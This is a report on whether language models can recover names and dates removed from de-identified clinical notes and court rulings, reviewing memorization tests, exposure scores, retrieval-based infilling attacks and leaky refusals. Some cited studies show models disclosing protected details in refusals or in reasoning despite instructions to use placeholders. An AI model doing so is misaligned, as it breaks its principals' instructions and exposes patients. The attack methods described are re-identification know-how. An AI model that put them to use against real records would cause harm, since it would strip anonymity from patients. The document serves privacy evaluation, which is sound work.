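For a patient named Smith, P(hit | no source) is how often the model writes "Smith" in similar gaps when it has no source for the name. A tester can estimate this from the model's answers for other patients. If the model always writes "Smith", this probability is 1, and a correct "Smith" is no evidence of a source, even if the name is rare in the population.

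Suppose, using invented figures, that a model with a source for the name gives the right one 90 percent of the time, while a model without a source writes "Smith" in 5 percent of gaps and "Thornbury" in 1 of every 100,000. The likelihood ratio in favor of a source is then 0.9 / 0.05 = 18 for a correct "Smith" and 0.9 / 0.00001 = 90,000 for a correct "Thornbury". The probability that the model had a source also depends on how likely that was before it gave the name.

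| Probability of a source before the test | After a correct "Smith" | After a correct "Thornbury" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 90% |
| 1 in 10 | 67% | 99.99% |

The top row might apply to a public chatbot that has never had access to the original notes, and the bottom row to a model that was trained on them. If the name is rare, luck is no longer the main alternative explanation for a match, so it becomes more important to check whether the tester put the name in the prompt or compared the output with a surrogate instead of the true name.

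One correct name is hardly evidence that a model can restore names in general if the failed attempts aren't reported. A model that always answers "Smith" will almost certainly be right at least once in 1,000 patients. The claimed hit on a MIMIC-III patient, described in the next section, needs the same scrutiny, starting with whether anyone could compare the name with the original.

### Known originals and fair comparisons

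A sound test needs the original text, so that every answer can be marked right or wrong. In *Re-identification of De-identified Documents with Autoregressive Infilling*, Charpentier and Lison (2025) masked documents that they already had in full, including synthetic clinical notes about fictional patients. They first gave the model no documents to consult, then general background documents, then also the originals of the other masked texts, and finally the original of the text it had to complete. If accuracy rises when the background documents are added, the additional correct answers come from those documents. The final level measures only how well the system can find and copy an answer that it already has.

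The test also needs a simple baseline. In Jayaraman and Evans's experiments, always predicting the most common value beat three attacks in three of four settings. A surname attack on MIMIC-III should likewise have to do better than guessing "Smith", or "Nguyen" where the context favours it.

A fair comparison separates what the model learned about one person from what it would have answered for anyone. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, studied models fine-tuned (trained further) on conversations that contained invented personal details. When they compared models or varied what the attacker knew, they ran the same attack before and after fine-tuning and counted only the improvement. They left New York and Los Angeles out of the test of home cities, because the original model gave those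 answers to almost every prompt. Their attack makes a similar correction to its rankings of cities and birth dates. It scores each candidate by

```
log P(candidate | prompt about the person) − log P(candidate | general prompt)
```

where the general prompt might be "The date of birth is". A common date scores well on both terms, so its advantage largely cancels out.

Decoys serve the same purpose for names. The tester mixes the true surname with false ones that are about equally common and equally plausible for the patient, then checks whether the model favours the true one. Without that matching, the model would favour "Smith" over "Thornbury" in almost any list because "Smith" is more common. Surrogate names need similar care. Lehman and colleagues gave every patient a different false surname, so a model that always answered "Smith" could be right for one patient at most. Lucky guesses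 are therefore less likely in their data than they would be with the real names.

Another control uses patients whose notes were not in the model's training data. *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model that reveals a diagnosis memorised it or inferred it from details such as age and sex. For each diagnosis, the study selected 200 patients from the training data and 200 from outside it. In each set, 100 patients had the diagnosis and 100 did not, and the groups were matched on age, sex and number of notes. If the model does equally well on patients outside the training data, it must be inferring the diagnosis from the prompt. A tester could do the same with surnames if the model's developer discloses whose notes were in the training data.

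### Ranking the true name: exposure

A model may have partly memorised a name without ever writing it. Carlini and colleagues devised a measure called exposure to detect this. The tester lists all the candidate strings, ranks them by the probability that the model gives each one, and finds the position of the true string:

```
exposure = log2(number of candidates) − log2(rank of the true string)
```

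With 1,024 candidate surnames, a true name ranked first has an exposure of 10, one ranked eighth has 7, and one in the middle of the list has 1. Exposure rises by one point each time the true name's rank number halves.

Carlini and colleagues inserted the sentence "The random number is 281265017" into a model's training data and compared it with versions containing other nine-digit sequences. The inserted number ranked first among the billion candidates, which gives the highest possible exposure, about 30. The model gave it about 15 times the probability of the second-ranked number, which differed by one digit.

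*A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure* (Jagielski, 2023) calculates the exposure to expect by chance. If the model has learned nothing about the inserted strings, their median exposure is 1 and their mean is about 1.44, so a small positive value is weak evidence of memorization. Testing many patients can also produce large values by chance. Among 1,000 patients, about one would reach an exposure of 10, the maximum on a list of 1,024 candidates.

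These chance figures apply only if all candidates are equally likely to begin with. That is a reasonable assumption for random digits but not for surnames, because a model might rank "Smith" first, for a score of 10, without having memorised anything. Using matched decoys solves most of this problem, as does comparing the rank with that from a model that never trained on the notes.

A model can also rank a name highly without producing it. In the random-number experiment, the top-ranked number began with 2, but the most likely first digit was 0, so a program that chose the most likely digit at each step would have missed that number. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) therefore measures exposure and recovery separately. For a masked note, exposure can show that a model has learned something about a name, but the model must produce the name to restore it.

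### Why dates, places, hospitals and sex are easier

MIMIC-III does not mask the patient's sex, and pronouns reveal it in most notes, so a model that writes "she" has not restored a redacted identifier. Knowing the sex does make first names easier to guess, particularly for men. According to the U.S. Census Bureau, 16 percent of men have one of the ten most common male names, compared with slightly under 8 percent of women for the ten most common female names.

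A redacted hospital or place name has few plausible values. The MIMIC-III patients are known to have been treated in Boston, so most of them probably lived nearby, and any transfers came from a limited number of hospitals. A model that fills a location gap with "Boston" will often be right, for the same reason that "New York" was often right in Furukawa and Oprea's test. Surnames have many more possible values. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Hispanic Surnames Rise in Popularity* (2017) counts about 6.3 million surnames in the 2010 census, 62 percent of which appeared only once.

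Dates vary more, and a full date of birth has tens of thousands of possible values. Furukawa and Oprea's attack used a model fine-tuned on medical conversations and gave it only a user's name. The correct city was among the model's 50 best candidates 15.7 percent of the time, and the correct date of birth was among them 0.2 percent of the time.

The shifted admission date in MIMIC-III leaves only about 150 candidates for the real one. Picking one at random is slightly less likely to succeed than answering "Smith" for a surname, but the rest of the note can narrow the dates much further. Mrs. Thornbury fell on ice, which points to days around freezing weather, and Boston's weather records are public. The note helps less with her surname, because once the model has used her sex, age and likely background, nothing else in it favors "Thornbury" over "Thornton".

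## What ordinary models do when given MIMIC notes: completions and refusals

*Safeguarding Ethical AI* (Kollapally and Geller, 2024) reported that a general-purpose language model had produced a MIMIC-III patient's name and dates of admission and discharge. The model was publicly available to download and had not been asked for a name. If confirmed, the case would mean that a model with no known access to the original notes can restore a real identifier, but the details of the study point to other explanations.

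### A classification task with unexpected output

Kollapally and Geller, computer scientists at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, tested whether identifiers could surface during routine text processing, without any technique designed to extract them. They hand-labelled 700 paragraphs from MIMIC-III notes by whether each described the patient's social circumstances, such as housing, family or drug use, and half did. They then asked four models to make the same judgment, with instructions to act only as a classifier and not to summarise the text.

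The models were Llama 2 (7 billion weights), Mistral (7 billion), Vicuna (13 billion) and a version of Google's FLAN. All four ran on a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory, as quantized copies that store each weight in about five bits instead of 16 or 32. The paper describes FLAN as a model with 137 billion weights, which would take up about 86 gigabytes at that precision. But the FLAN file it lists is only 2.19 gigabytes, and the file name suggests a model with 3 billion weights. The FLAN results therefore probably come from a far weaker model than the one described.

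Each model did the task first with only the instruction and then with eight labelled examples in the prompt. Kollapally and Geller checked the output by hand for names, addresses, dates of birth and other sensitive content.

| Model | With the instruction only | With eight examples |
|---|---|---|
| FLAN | Court testimony, emails between clinicians, false political news, many names | Yes, No or "impossible to say" |
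| Llama 2 | "True" for every passage, plus irrelevant text; no identifiers reported | True or False only |
| Mistral | Summaries with added material, including the one patient name and its two dates | True or False, plus case reports, surnames, email addresses and street addresses |
| Vicuna | "True" for every passage, plus database commands and Python code; no identifiers reported | True or False in varying formats; no identifiers reported |

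FLAN stopped adding extra text once the prompt contained examples. This suggests that the instruction alone had not been enough to make the model follow the required format, and that it had continued writing in the style of documents from its training data. One of its outputs ends with a request for a summary "below", much like an exercise from the instruction datasets that developers use to train such models. Mistral kept adding text even with the examples.

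### Where the patient's name could have come from

Kollapally and Geller replaced all names in the paper with tags to avoid repeating the disclosure they were criticising. They don't print the passage that led Mistral to write the patient's name or the model's output, and they don't explain how they knew the name was the patient's. They write in the introduction that they could "potentially" re-identify private data, but in the conclusion they write that they identified one patient's data.

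They worked with the same MIMIC-III files as any other user, which contain no list of patients' names and have all their dates shifted. If Mistral's admission and discharge dates matched the patient's record, they were the shifted dates, and the model most likely copied them from the prompt. If they were dates between 2001 and 2012, only someone who knew the patient's offset could tell whether they were right. Likewise, the name could match something in the files only if the masking program had missed it there, in which case Mistral repeated a missed identifier.

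Mistral may also have made up the name. Four models, two prompt versions and 700 passages give up to 5,600 outputs, some full of names, so it would be unsurprising to find a plausible name next to a plausible pair of dates. The study had no control for this, such as decoy names or a count of how often Mistral names a patient when the passage has no masked name. The paper also does not report comparing the name with the hospital's original note. Kollapally and Geller keep the unredacted outputs in a private repository, so readers cannot investigate further.

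Kollapally and Geller checked one output against an outside source. Mistral had written an account of a man convicted of several serious crimes, which they attribute to a California state court report. They write that an obituary confirmed the information and gave the man's date of birth. The account did not concern a MIMIC patient and, they note, had nothing to do with the passage in the prompt.

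The obituary is weak evidence even about the man in the court story. The output places his conviction in Dauphin County, Pennsylvania, and describes him as still in prison. An obituary can show that someone with that name existed and when he was born, but it would rarely list his convictions. Mistral may have reproduced a real court document, or it may have attached a real person's name to fictional crimes.

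### The other "re-identified" passages

In the paper's first FLAN example, the input is one sentence in which a nurse practitioner advises against giving a patient more pain medication because he misuses drugs. FLAN responded with a long account of a heart patient, a doctor's career and a police search for a confused man. Kollapally and Geller count the doctor's surname, the hospital and the location of the police department as re-identified, though they note that the input sentence contained no de-identified information. FLAN therefore had no masked identifier to restore, and its story does not appear to be about the same patient.

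Another FLAN output, which the paper labels as re-identified clinical data, begins with what looks like court testimony about suicide attempts. It ends with a fragment about a woman who has hypertension and lives with her husband, next to the date 2116-1-3. This can't be a real treatment date, because the patients were treated between 2001 and 2012. It falls in the range to which MIMIC shifts its dates and has the format MIMIC-III uses inside its brackets. The fragment also closely resembles a MIMIC passage that the paper prints elsewhere as a prompt for Mistral. FLAN probably copied this ending from its prompt.

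Given the same passage, Mistral added a history of depression, an overdose of an antidepressant, cocaine intoxication and asthma. Kollapally and Geller write that the model inferred these facts, although the passage mentions none of them. This claim, unlike the one about the name, is easy to test, because MIMIC leaves diagnoses unmasked. Any credentialed user could check whether the patient's other notes mention an overdose, but the paper does not report such a check.

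In one case, Mistral's output contradicted the passage it was given. The passage describes a patient who lives in a shelter and becomes agitated, which staff attribute to a psychiatric condition. Mistral produced a personal profile with an age, a religion, a college, hobbies, four children and a former job as a nurse, but gave the patient's mental health history as "None at present". A model with real knowledge of the patient would be unlikely to get wrong a fact stated in the passage, so the profile is almost certainly invented.

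The study gives much stronger evidence that models invent patient details than that they restore redacted ones. Small models received a clinical passage and an instruction, followed the instruction poorly, and wrote names, dates and medical histories that nobody had asked for. Such inventions can do harm without any privacy breach, for example if software copies an invented overdose into a patient's record.

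Some of the text may also have leaked from web pages in the models' training data. Email addresses and court testimony are common online, and some of Mistral's output mentioned Covid-19, which cannot have come from records that end in 2012. To show leakage, the researchers would have to find the same passages on the web. They could also have run the models on invented clinical passages. If court testimony still appeared, the MIMIC text would have played no part in producing it.

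### Testing newer models for memorised MIMIC text

Two studies from 2026 tested more directly whether models had memorised MIMIC notes. Both gave a model the beginning of a real note, asked for the rest, and measured how much of the continuation matched the withheld text word for word.

*EarlyDx* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents a diagnostic test for language models, built from the MIMIC-IV records of 154,834 emergency visits. To check whether the models they were testing had already seen the data, the team cut radiology reports off in the middle of the findings section and had three large models continue them. Radiologists use many stock phrases, so a model can match a few words without having seen the report. The team therefore also compared each continuation with a randomly chosen report from the same collection.

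| Model | Longest matching run, true report (average tokens) | Longest matching run, random report | Exact ten-token matches, true report | Exact ten-token matches, random report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3.2 | 1.3 | 6.3% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.2 | 1.7 | 3.2% | 0% |
| Nemotron-550B | 2.9 | 1.6 | 0% | 0% |

The longest match in the test was twelve tokens. Li and colleagues conclude that this is too little to establish memorisation, particularly because the samples for the two proprietary models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, were small. They also say they cannot rule out earlier exposure, since a model can learn from a text without being able to reproduce it verbatim.

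The random report is a rather easy comparison. If the first half of a report is about a chest X-ray, the second half will be too, while the random report may describe a broken ankle. A model that was never trained on MIMIC would therefore still match the true report better than the random one. One stock sentence, "There is no focal consolidation, pleural effusion or pneumothorax", is nine words and more than nine tokens. A stricter test would compare the continuation with another report on the same type of scan whose first half was nearly identical. It could also include reports from a hospital that has never released any, where a model's matches could come only from stock phrases.

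Balachandran (2026), in *Osler*, tested Osler-4B, a small model that had definitely trained on MIMIC-IV. About 35 percent of the examples in its training collection came from that dataset. The model chooses between given options, such as whether a discharge summary supports a diagnosis. When Balachandran gave it the first 128 tokens of each of 300 discharge notes, no continuation matched the original for more than one token in a row.

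That result offers limited reassurance. Even the random reports in the radiology test produced average runs of 1.3 to 1.7 tokens, so a model that wrote ordinary clinical prose should have matched a short phrase somewhere in 300 notes. Osler-4B matched at most one token, which suggests that the model, which its developer trained to score options, could hardly continue a note at all. Training also used only about 15.5 percent of the collection, so the model may never have processed many of its notes. A larger version, Osler-9B, could not be tested this way because it has no component for producing text.

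Balachandran also tried to tell from the models' scores which records they had trained on. For Osler-4B the AUC was 0.564, where 0.5 is chance. The original model already scored 0.540 before any training on MIMIC, because the training records came from earlier years than the comparison records and differed slightly in wording and kinds of cases. Training therefore added only about 0.025. For Osler-9B it added 0.047, just under the 0.05 limit that Balachandran had set in advance for releasing the models. The models seem to retain a faint trace of their training records, but this trace shows at most that a record was in the training data, not what the record says.

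### Why a memorised note still contains the mask

Suppose that a future test finds a model that can recite MIMIC notes perfectly. It would still not know the patients' names, because the released files do not contain them. If the MIMIC-III version of Mrs. Thornbury's note were in the training data, a perfect recitation would read:

```
Mrs. [**Known lastname 4127**] discharged home [**2151-3-1**].
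```

A model that had memorised the MIMIC-IV version would produce three underscores in each gap. Training on masked notes makes a placeholder the most probable text there, so more exposure to MIMIC should make a model less likely to write a real name. It would also make the model more likely to write dates in the 2100s, which could also explain why FLAN produced 2116, if its training data included MIMIC text.

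The exception is a name that the masking program missed. If "Ruth" remained in the released file, a model that memorised the note could reproduce the name, but any MIMIC user could also find it by searching the file.

A model that has memorised masked notes can still matter for privacy, because someone with a few lines of a note could use it to obtain the rest, including diagnoses and family circumstances, without signing the MIMIC agreement.

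### Refusals that repeat what is in the prompt

A model given a masked note and asked for the patient's name may refuse. It might write that it cannot share the name, which sounds as if it is withholding a name it has. Several recent studies have found that refusals can reveal private information, but none used masked clinical notes.

In the simplest case, a refusal reveals the detail it is meant to withhold. *Leaky Thoughts* (Green, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models as personal assistants. Each prompt contained an invented user's profile, with 26 details such as age, address and medical conditions, and asked the assistant for one of them while it was carrying out a task such as booking a restaurant. The assistant was supposed to refuse if the task did not require that detail. In some answers, the model refused but revealed the detail in its explanation, for instance by noting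 that the user's chronic back pain had not been shared with the restaurant service. The paper labels such answers "refuse_and_leak".

In another of their examples, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 correctly refused to give a user's age. It then resumed reasoning inside its answer, wrote that the user was 41, and refused again. The team had told the reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, to use placeholders for personal details in those steps. DeepSeek-R1 used a placeholder in about 5 percent of its reasoning texts, and the other seven reasoning models did so in about 1 percent or less. Private details appeared in 19 to 78 percent of the texts, depending on the model.

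Refusals that quote the protected value can make up a large share of leaks. In tests with trade documents, *Subjects, Not Authors* (Lee and Lee, 2026) found 52 answers that disclosed a protected value, and 27 of them were such refusals.

In all these tests the secret was in the prompt, so the models only had to copy it. When a note has been masked, a refusal can repeat the placeholder, the patient's age or occupation, or a name that the masking program missed, but it cannot quote a name that was removed everywhere. If a name does appear in a refusal, the first step is to search the prompt for it, because a model that repeats a name from the prompt has not restored it.

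The findings matter more for a model that a hospital has trained on its original notes. Such a model might decline to name a patient in its answer but write the name in its reasoning, where a tester who looked only at final answers would miss it. Testers would still have to compare any name they found there with the original, because a model can also write guesses in its reasoning.

### Refusals that depend on the kind of request

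Models refuse some kinds of question more often than others, whether or not they have the answer. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) studied the memory features of ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika. They set up accounts for two invented people, told the assistants up to 83 facts about each, and later tried to get the facts back. They chose unusual facts that the assistants could not easily guess. Refusals were most common for identifiers such as passport numbers, at 31.3 percent, and rare for preferences, at 4.8 percent. Refusals also varied by product, with Gemini citing a privacy or safety policy in 27.5 percent of its responses and Replika in 2.5 percent.

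The researchers then deleted the assistants' memories and asked again. The share of responses that withheld the requested fact rose from about 69 to 85.8 percent. Jarin and colleagues warn against reading this as greater caution, since the assistants had much less to disclose after deletion. Deletion was incomplete, and all five products still revealed some facts. Even so, a failure to disclose is poor evidence that a model has something to hide, because the assistants withheld facts more often when they had less information.

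A request for the name of a hospital patient combines an identifier with medical information, so a cautious model is likely to refuse it whatever it knows. Bayes' rule shows how little such a refusal reveals. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model refuses 99 percent of these requests if it has a source for the name and 95 percent if it does not. The likelihood ratio is then

```
0.99 / 0.95 ≈ 1.04
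```

so a refusal raises the odds that the model has a source by only 4 percent. If those odds were 1 in 10,000 before the request, they are still about 1 in 10,000 afterwards.

An invented note can help check whether a refusal shows that a model knows a patient's name. Mrs. Thornbury does not exist, so no training data can contain her true name. If a model refuses to name her as often as it refuses to name real patients with similar notes, the form of the request is enough to explain the refusals. If it writes "I can't reveal her name" about an invented patient, it is using a stock phrase, so the same wording about a real patient should not count as evidence that it knows the name.

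### Refusals that differ between the true name and false ones

A refusal would be more informative if it depended on whether a suggested name was correct. If a tester asked a model about several possible surnames for the same patient, and the model declined to discuss "Thornbury" but ruled out the others, the tester could learn the name without the model ever stating it.

There is good evidence that a refusal can leave a secret exposed in this way when the model has the relevant information. *TUPLE-Bench* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested nine decision models, which return a score for every available option as well as their choice. The 1,440 test cases were invented problems in delivery, equipment repair and computing, such as a parcel delayed by a missed transfer. The models were given evidence of the cause but told to keep the cause from the recipient by choosing "withhold" from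 a list that also contained 16 possible causes.

Eight of the nine models chose "withhold" at least some of the time. When they did, the highest-scoring of the remaining options was the true cause in 87.5 to 99.9 percent of cases, depending on the model, compared with about 6 percent for guessing. The ninth model never chose "withhold" and picked the correct cause in 97 percent of cases.

In a second experiment, Yang and colleagues removed the causes from the list, so the models could choose only a broad category such as "delay". They then trained a program to infer from the output which of two causes applied to each case. The program was right 51 to 58 percent of the time when given only the chosen category, barely better than chance, and 63 to 75 percent of the time when given all the scores. The scores therefore contained information about the cause, even though the models had not been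 asked to name it.

The cases in this experiment came in pairs that shared a public description and broad category. The two cases in a pair differed only in the true cause and the private evidence for it, so any difference between the model's outputs beyond random variation had to come from that evidence.

Suppose the same design is applied to two patients' notes that become identical once their names are masked. A model that has only the masked text receives the same input for both patients, so its probabilities, refusals and scores must be the same apart from random variation, and they cannot show which patient is Mrs. Thornbury. This limits the comparison, since the decision models could reveal the cause only because their input contained evidence of it. The independence argument about guessed names also applies to refusals, because the model computes them from the note and the question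 too.

Refusal rates can still vary between names for reasons unrelated to the patient. A model might refuse more often if a surname belongs to a celebrity or is rare enough to seem to identify a particular person. To distinguish this effect from knowledge of the patient, the tester can ask about each name with more than one note. Here are invented refusal rates for Mrs. Thornbury and a second patient, Mrs. Hallett.

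| Name in the question | Note in the prompt | Refusals without a source | Refusals with a source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thornbury | Mrs. Thornbury's | 80% | 90% |
| Thornbury | Mrs. Hallett's | 80% | 80% |
| Hallett | Mrs. Thornbury's | 60% | 60% |
| Hallett | Mrs. Hallett's | 60% | 70% |

Without a source, "Thornbury" draws more refusals than "Hallett" for both notes. A tester who looked only at Mrs. Thornbury's note would see refusals of 80 percent for the true name and 60 percent for the false one, and might wrongly conclude that the model knew her. With a source, each name draws ten points more refusals when paired with the right note, and this extra difference is the evidence to look for.

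The two notes must also make both names about equally plausible, since a model might respond differently to a name just because it fits the note. The name must not remain anywhere in the note, or the model could simply match it to the text.

One pair of patients is not enough, because refusal rates fluctuate. Suppose a hospital tests 200 patients with ten surnames each, one true and nine well-matched decoys, and asks about every name several times. If the model has no source for the true names, the true name should have the highest refusal rate for about 20 patients, with ties broken at random. The number would fall between 12 and 28 about 95 percent of the time. A result of 60 would be strong evidence that the refusals depend on the true name. The hospital should decide before the test whether it expects more or fewer refusals for true names, since checking for both afterwards makes a striking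 result more likely to occur by chance.

Outsiders can run this test only with surrogate names, on a model they have trained themselves. That would still show whether refusals can reveal a memorised name. A tester who can see the model's probabilities can rank the candidate names by exposure instead of relying on refusals. The ranking matters most for a model trained on original notes, because it could refuse every request and still assign the highest probability to the patient's real name.

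## Controlled experiments in filling masks when the original text is known

Filling the placeholders in MIMIC-III is easier than checking the answers. *Enhancing Clinical Models with Pseudo Data for De-identification* (2025) replaced the tags to create training data for de-identification software. The program drew names from a list for tags that clearly marked a person, and used a masked language model's guesses for about a million tags that marked places or were ambiguous. One of the guessed places was Kansas, which is unlikely for patients in Boston. Without the original text, there was no way to tell how many guesses were right.

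Charpentier and Lison could score every guess because they had the original texts. They used 298 Wikipedia biographies, 127 rulings of the European Court of Human Rights, and 298 synthetic clinical notes about 85 fictional patients. The patient simulator Synthea generated the patients' records, and a GPT-4-based tool wrote the notes from them.

### How the attack fills a document

The attack starts with a collection of documents that the attacker is assumed to have, called background knowledge. For Mrs. Thornbury's note, the collection might include local newspapers and parish newsletters. A search program compares the masked note with every document, keeps the 100 most similar, and splits them into overlapping passages of about 600 characters.

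A second search program then works on one gap at a time, using the words around it to look for passages likely to contain the missing string. Charpentier and Lison trained it on masked biographies, counting a passage as relevant if it contained the right string anywhere. They acknowledge that this test is crude. For example, a passage about four gold medals counts as relevant to any gap whose answer is "four".

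A language model receives the best passages and the text around the gap, then writes the missing string. The program inserts the answer and repeats the process with another random gap until it has filled them all. Earlier answers become part of the context for later ones, so a wrong surname in one sentence can lead to the same wrong surname in the next.

Charpentier and Lison compared two models for filling the masks. They fine-tuned GLM, which has 335 million parameters, for the task and used Mistral-Nemo, which has 12 billion, without further training. Finally, a ranking model read the completed document and ordered a list of candidate people by how well each name fit.

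### Results on the clinical notes

At the second of the four levels of background knowledge, the general documents were 1,146 synthetic patient records, including those of the 85 patients. The third level added the unmasked originals of the other notes, and the fourth added the original of the note itself. The table shows the percentage of gaps that the model filled with the exact original string.

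| Documents available | GLM, all gaps | Mistral, all gaps | GLM, people's names | Mistral, people's names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.3 | 4.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Patient records | 18.9 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Records and other notes | 42.3 | 19.9 | 14.8 | 19.5 |
| All of these and the note itself | 90.9 | 30.2 | 83.5 | 44.5 |

Most of the 18.3 percent of masked strings that GLM restored without documents are not protected by any privacy rule. Charpentier and Lison masked the notes with a general program for recognising named entities, which also covers plain numbers, percentages and words like "first". GLM restored 48 percent of the plain numbers and 30 percent of the ordinals, but no towns, states or countries. It restored 9.8 percent of dates, but that category includes periods such as "two weeks", so the figure does not measure how often GLM could restore an admission date.

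For people's names, the score without documents was lower than the 0.8 percent that always answering "Smith" would get on American surnames. The comparison is rough because some of the masked strings may have been full names, which are harder to match. Still, the result provides no evidence that either model could work out a name from the rest of the note.

The patient records made almost no difference, although they should have helped. Where the retrieved records contained the missing string, the second search program ranked a passage with that string first 94 percent of the time. Some of those passages probably contained it by coincidence, such as a "2" in another patient's record. Charpentier and Lison also suspect that the records' format, a list of labelled fields, caused difficulty. The result is therefore weak evidence that notes are safe from someone who holds a hospital's structured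 records. A current model might match the notes to the records much better.

Adding the other notes helped far more. The 85 patients averaged 3.5 notes each, so the collection often included an unmasked note about the same patient. GLM's score for towns, states and countries rose from 0.6 to 63 percent, probably because a patient's home town appeared in several notes. MIMIC users don't have this advantage, because the patient's other notes are masked too.

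Mistral did worse than the much smaller GLM, even with the original note in the collection. Charpentier and Lison think it had trouble telling similar notes apart. It also tended to reword its answers, which counts as wrong under exact-match scoring. At the fourth level, Mistral scored 30 percent on exact match and 58 percent on a measure that gives credit for shared words.

### Names in court rulings

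The court rulings provide a clearer test for direct identifiers, because human annotators had labeled each masked string as a direct identifier or a quasi-identifier. The general background documents were 28,569 legal summaries, reports and case notices. Charpentier and Lison also had Mistral write three articles about each test ruling from its unmasked text, so some background documents drew directly on the original.

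They later repeated the test with a newer model, Qwen3, which has 4 billion weights. Charpentier and Lison (2025), in *Stronger Re-identification Attacks through Reasoning and Aggregation*, tried several orders for filling the gaps, including one that began with the gaps where the model was most certain. They also combined the answers from several runs. Each candidate string c received the score

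```
score(c) = sum of p_i over all runs i that answered c
```

where p_i is the probability that the model gave its answer in run i. The string with the highest score went into the gap. The next table gives the percentage of direct identifiers that each model matched exactly, with the best result from any setting for Qwen3.

| Documents available | GLM | Mistral | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 0.0 | not tested |
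| General documents | 0.8 | 5.7 | 7.5 |
| General documents and other rulings | 0.8 | 0.9 | not tested |
| All of these and the original ruling | 28.6 | 15.4 | 81.5 |

Without the original, the models rarely found a direct identifier. Even Mistral's 5.7 percent is probably mostly case numbers, since with the general documents the model matched 6.2 percent of codes but only 1.1 percent of people's names. Quasi-identifiers were somewhat easier to find. GLM matched 0.9 percent of them with no documents and 12.1 percent with the general ones.

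Qwen3 improved mostly at copying from the original ruling. Its best score was nearly three times GLM's when the ruling was available, but only 1.8 points above Mistral's when it was not. A version of Qwen3 that reasons before answering produced the best results in both cases, but took about 25 times as long. Combining runs helped mainly with quasi-identifiers. Qwen3 is a small model by current standards, so a larger one might do better.

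One printed example, a case against Poland, illustrates why some names are easier to restore than others. The passage names the man who brought the case and the official who represented the government. With no documents, GLM wrote "Jan Klimczak" for both. Once other rulings were available, both models correctly named the official, who appeared in many Polish cases. They gave another person's name for the man who brought the case, and made the same mistake even when the original ruling was in the collection. In a hospital's notes, a doctor's name could likewise be easier to restore than a patient's, because Dr. Feldman would appear in the notes of many patients and Mrs. Thornbury only in her own.

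### What the 80 percent figure refers to

The abstract of the first paper reports that "as many as 80% of de-identified text spans can be successfully recovered". This figure comes from the Wikipedia biographies, and GLM reached it only when the collection contained the unmasked biography. The abstract also mentions clinical notes, so a reader could easily mistake the figure for the share of identifiers that a model can restore in a masked medical record.

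With no documents available, GLM matched 6.3 percent of the masked strings in the biographies. It matched 7.7 percent with the rest of Wikipedia available and 9.8 percent when the other biographies were added. For people's names, the figures were 0.8, 1.9 and 2.8 percent. The people in these biographies were notable enough to have an encyclopedia entry, and the models may have trained on the same texts they were filling in.

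### Picking the patient from a list

The ranking model's success depended more on the test notes than on the attack. The model had to choose among the 85 patients, so a random order would put the right one in the top ten about 12 percent of the time (10/85). With every mask still in place, the model ranked the right patient in the top ten for 57.0 percent of the notes. After GLM filled the gaps without documents, the figure rose to 62.4 percent.

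Correct names cannot explain much of that rise, since GLM got only 0.2 percent of names right. The ranking model was trained on completed documents, so it may have performed better on ordinary text than on text full of masks. The gain also amounts to only about 16 of the 298 notes, and some patients had as many as ten notes, so a few patients could account for all of it.

The 57 percent is harder to explain. A masked note usually reveals the patient's sex, but if half the candidates were women, this would leave about 42 names and a top-ten rate of only 24 percent. The ranking model also put the right patient first for 46.3 percent of the masked notes, where chance is 1.2 percent. Suppose that it recognised the patient in 46 percent of the notes and ordered the candidates at random for the rest. The right patient would then be in the top ten for

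```
0.46 + 0.54 × 10/85 ≈ 0.52
```

or 52 percent of the notes, which is close to the actual result. So in nearly half the notes, something seems to have pointed to one particular patient, while the others contained few useful clues.

Charpentier and Lison suggest that the software that wrote the synthetic notes left accidental patterns in them. Names that the masking program missed could also make the patients recognisable, as could training the ranking model on other notes about the same patients. Whatever the cause, the fictional patients were recognisable before the attack began, so the ranking results cannot be generalised to real notes. People in the court rulings were less recognisable at that stage. With all masks in place, the right person was among the top ten of 127 in 28.3 percent of cases, against 8 percent by chance. A MIMIC attacker without a shortlist would have to choose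 among 46,520 patients.

### People the models already knew about

Earlier experiments had higher success rates because they used famous people. In *Man vs the machine in the struggle for effective text anonymisation*, Patsakis and Lykousas (2023) used 1,080 short descriptions of 20 celebrities, which volunteers had written and a program called Textwash had masked. They told GPT-3.5 that each text described a celebrity and asked for the name. It was right for 72.6 percent of the texts, compared with 26.4 percent for human participants in an earlier study. The model's apparent confusion of J. K. Rowling with Sam Smith in eight texts also revealed that the labels on those texts had been swapped.

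A masked description of Mick Jagger still mentions a rock band's lead singer, a charismatic stage presence and a song about his dancing. GPT-3.5 had almost certainly trained on many articles that give the same details next to his name, and few hospital patients have been written about as much. The model also only had to name the person, which is easier than filling every gap in the text.

Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus (2023) found in *Anonymity at Risk?* that the result depends heavily on how famous the person is. GPT-4 got at least part of the name right for 71 percent of masked Wikipedia biographies, under generous rules that allowed five guesses and would accept "Max Orwell" for George Orwell. The models correctly named only one person across 7,673 anonymised rulings of Switzerland's highest court, and only the court could check the answers. GPT-4 was tested on just 50 of those rulings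 and declined to guess, so the low count mainly reflects the performance of smaller models.

Outside documents made some of the Swiss cases solvable. Nyffenegger and colleagues took seven rulings in which they had already identified the person by hand, and collected about 100 related news articles for each. They mixed these with 1,000 unrelated articles and gave GPT-4 the ones that best matched each ruling. GPT-4 named five of the seven people, but gave a full name for only one. This confirms that a model can combine details from several articles, but the researchers had already done the hardest part by finding cases with enough press coverage.

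Current models can do much of that searching themselves. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, tested them on 822 invented interviews based on the public web pages of real people, with all names removed. The best models identified 47 to 48 percent of the people with web search. Three open-weight models identified 15 to 28 percent without searching, from what they had learned in training. When the right person appeared in the search results, the models named that person more than 88 percent of the time.

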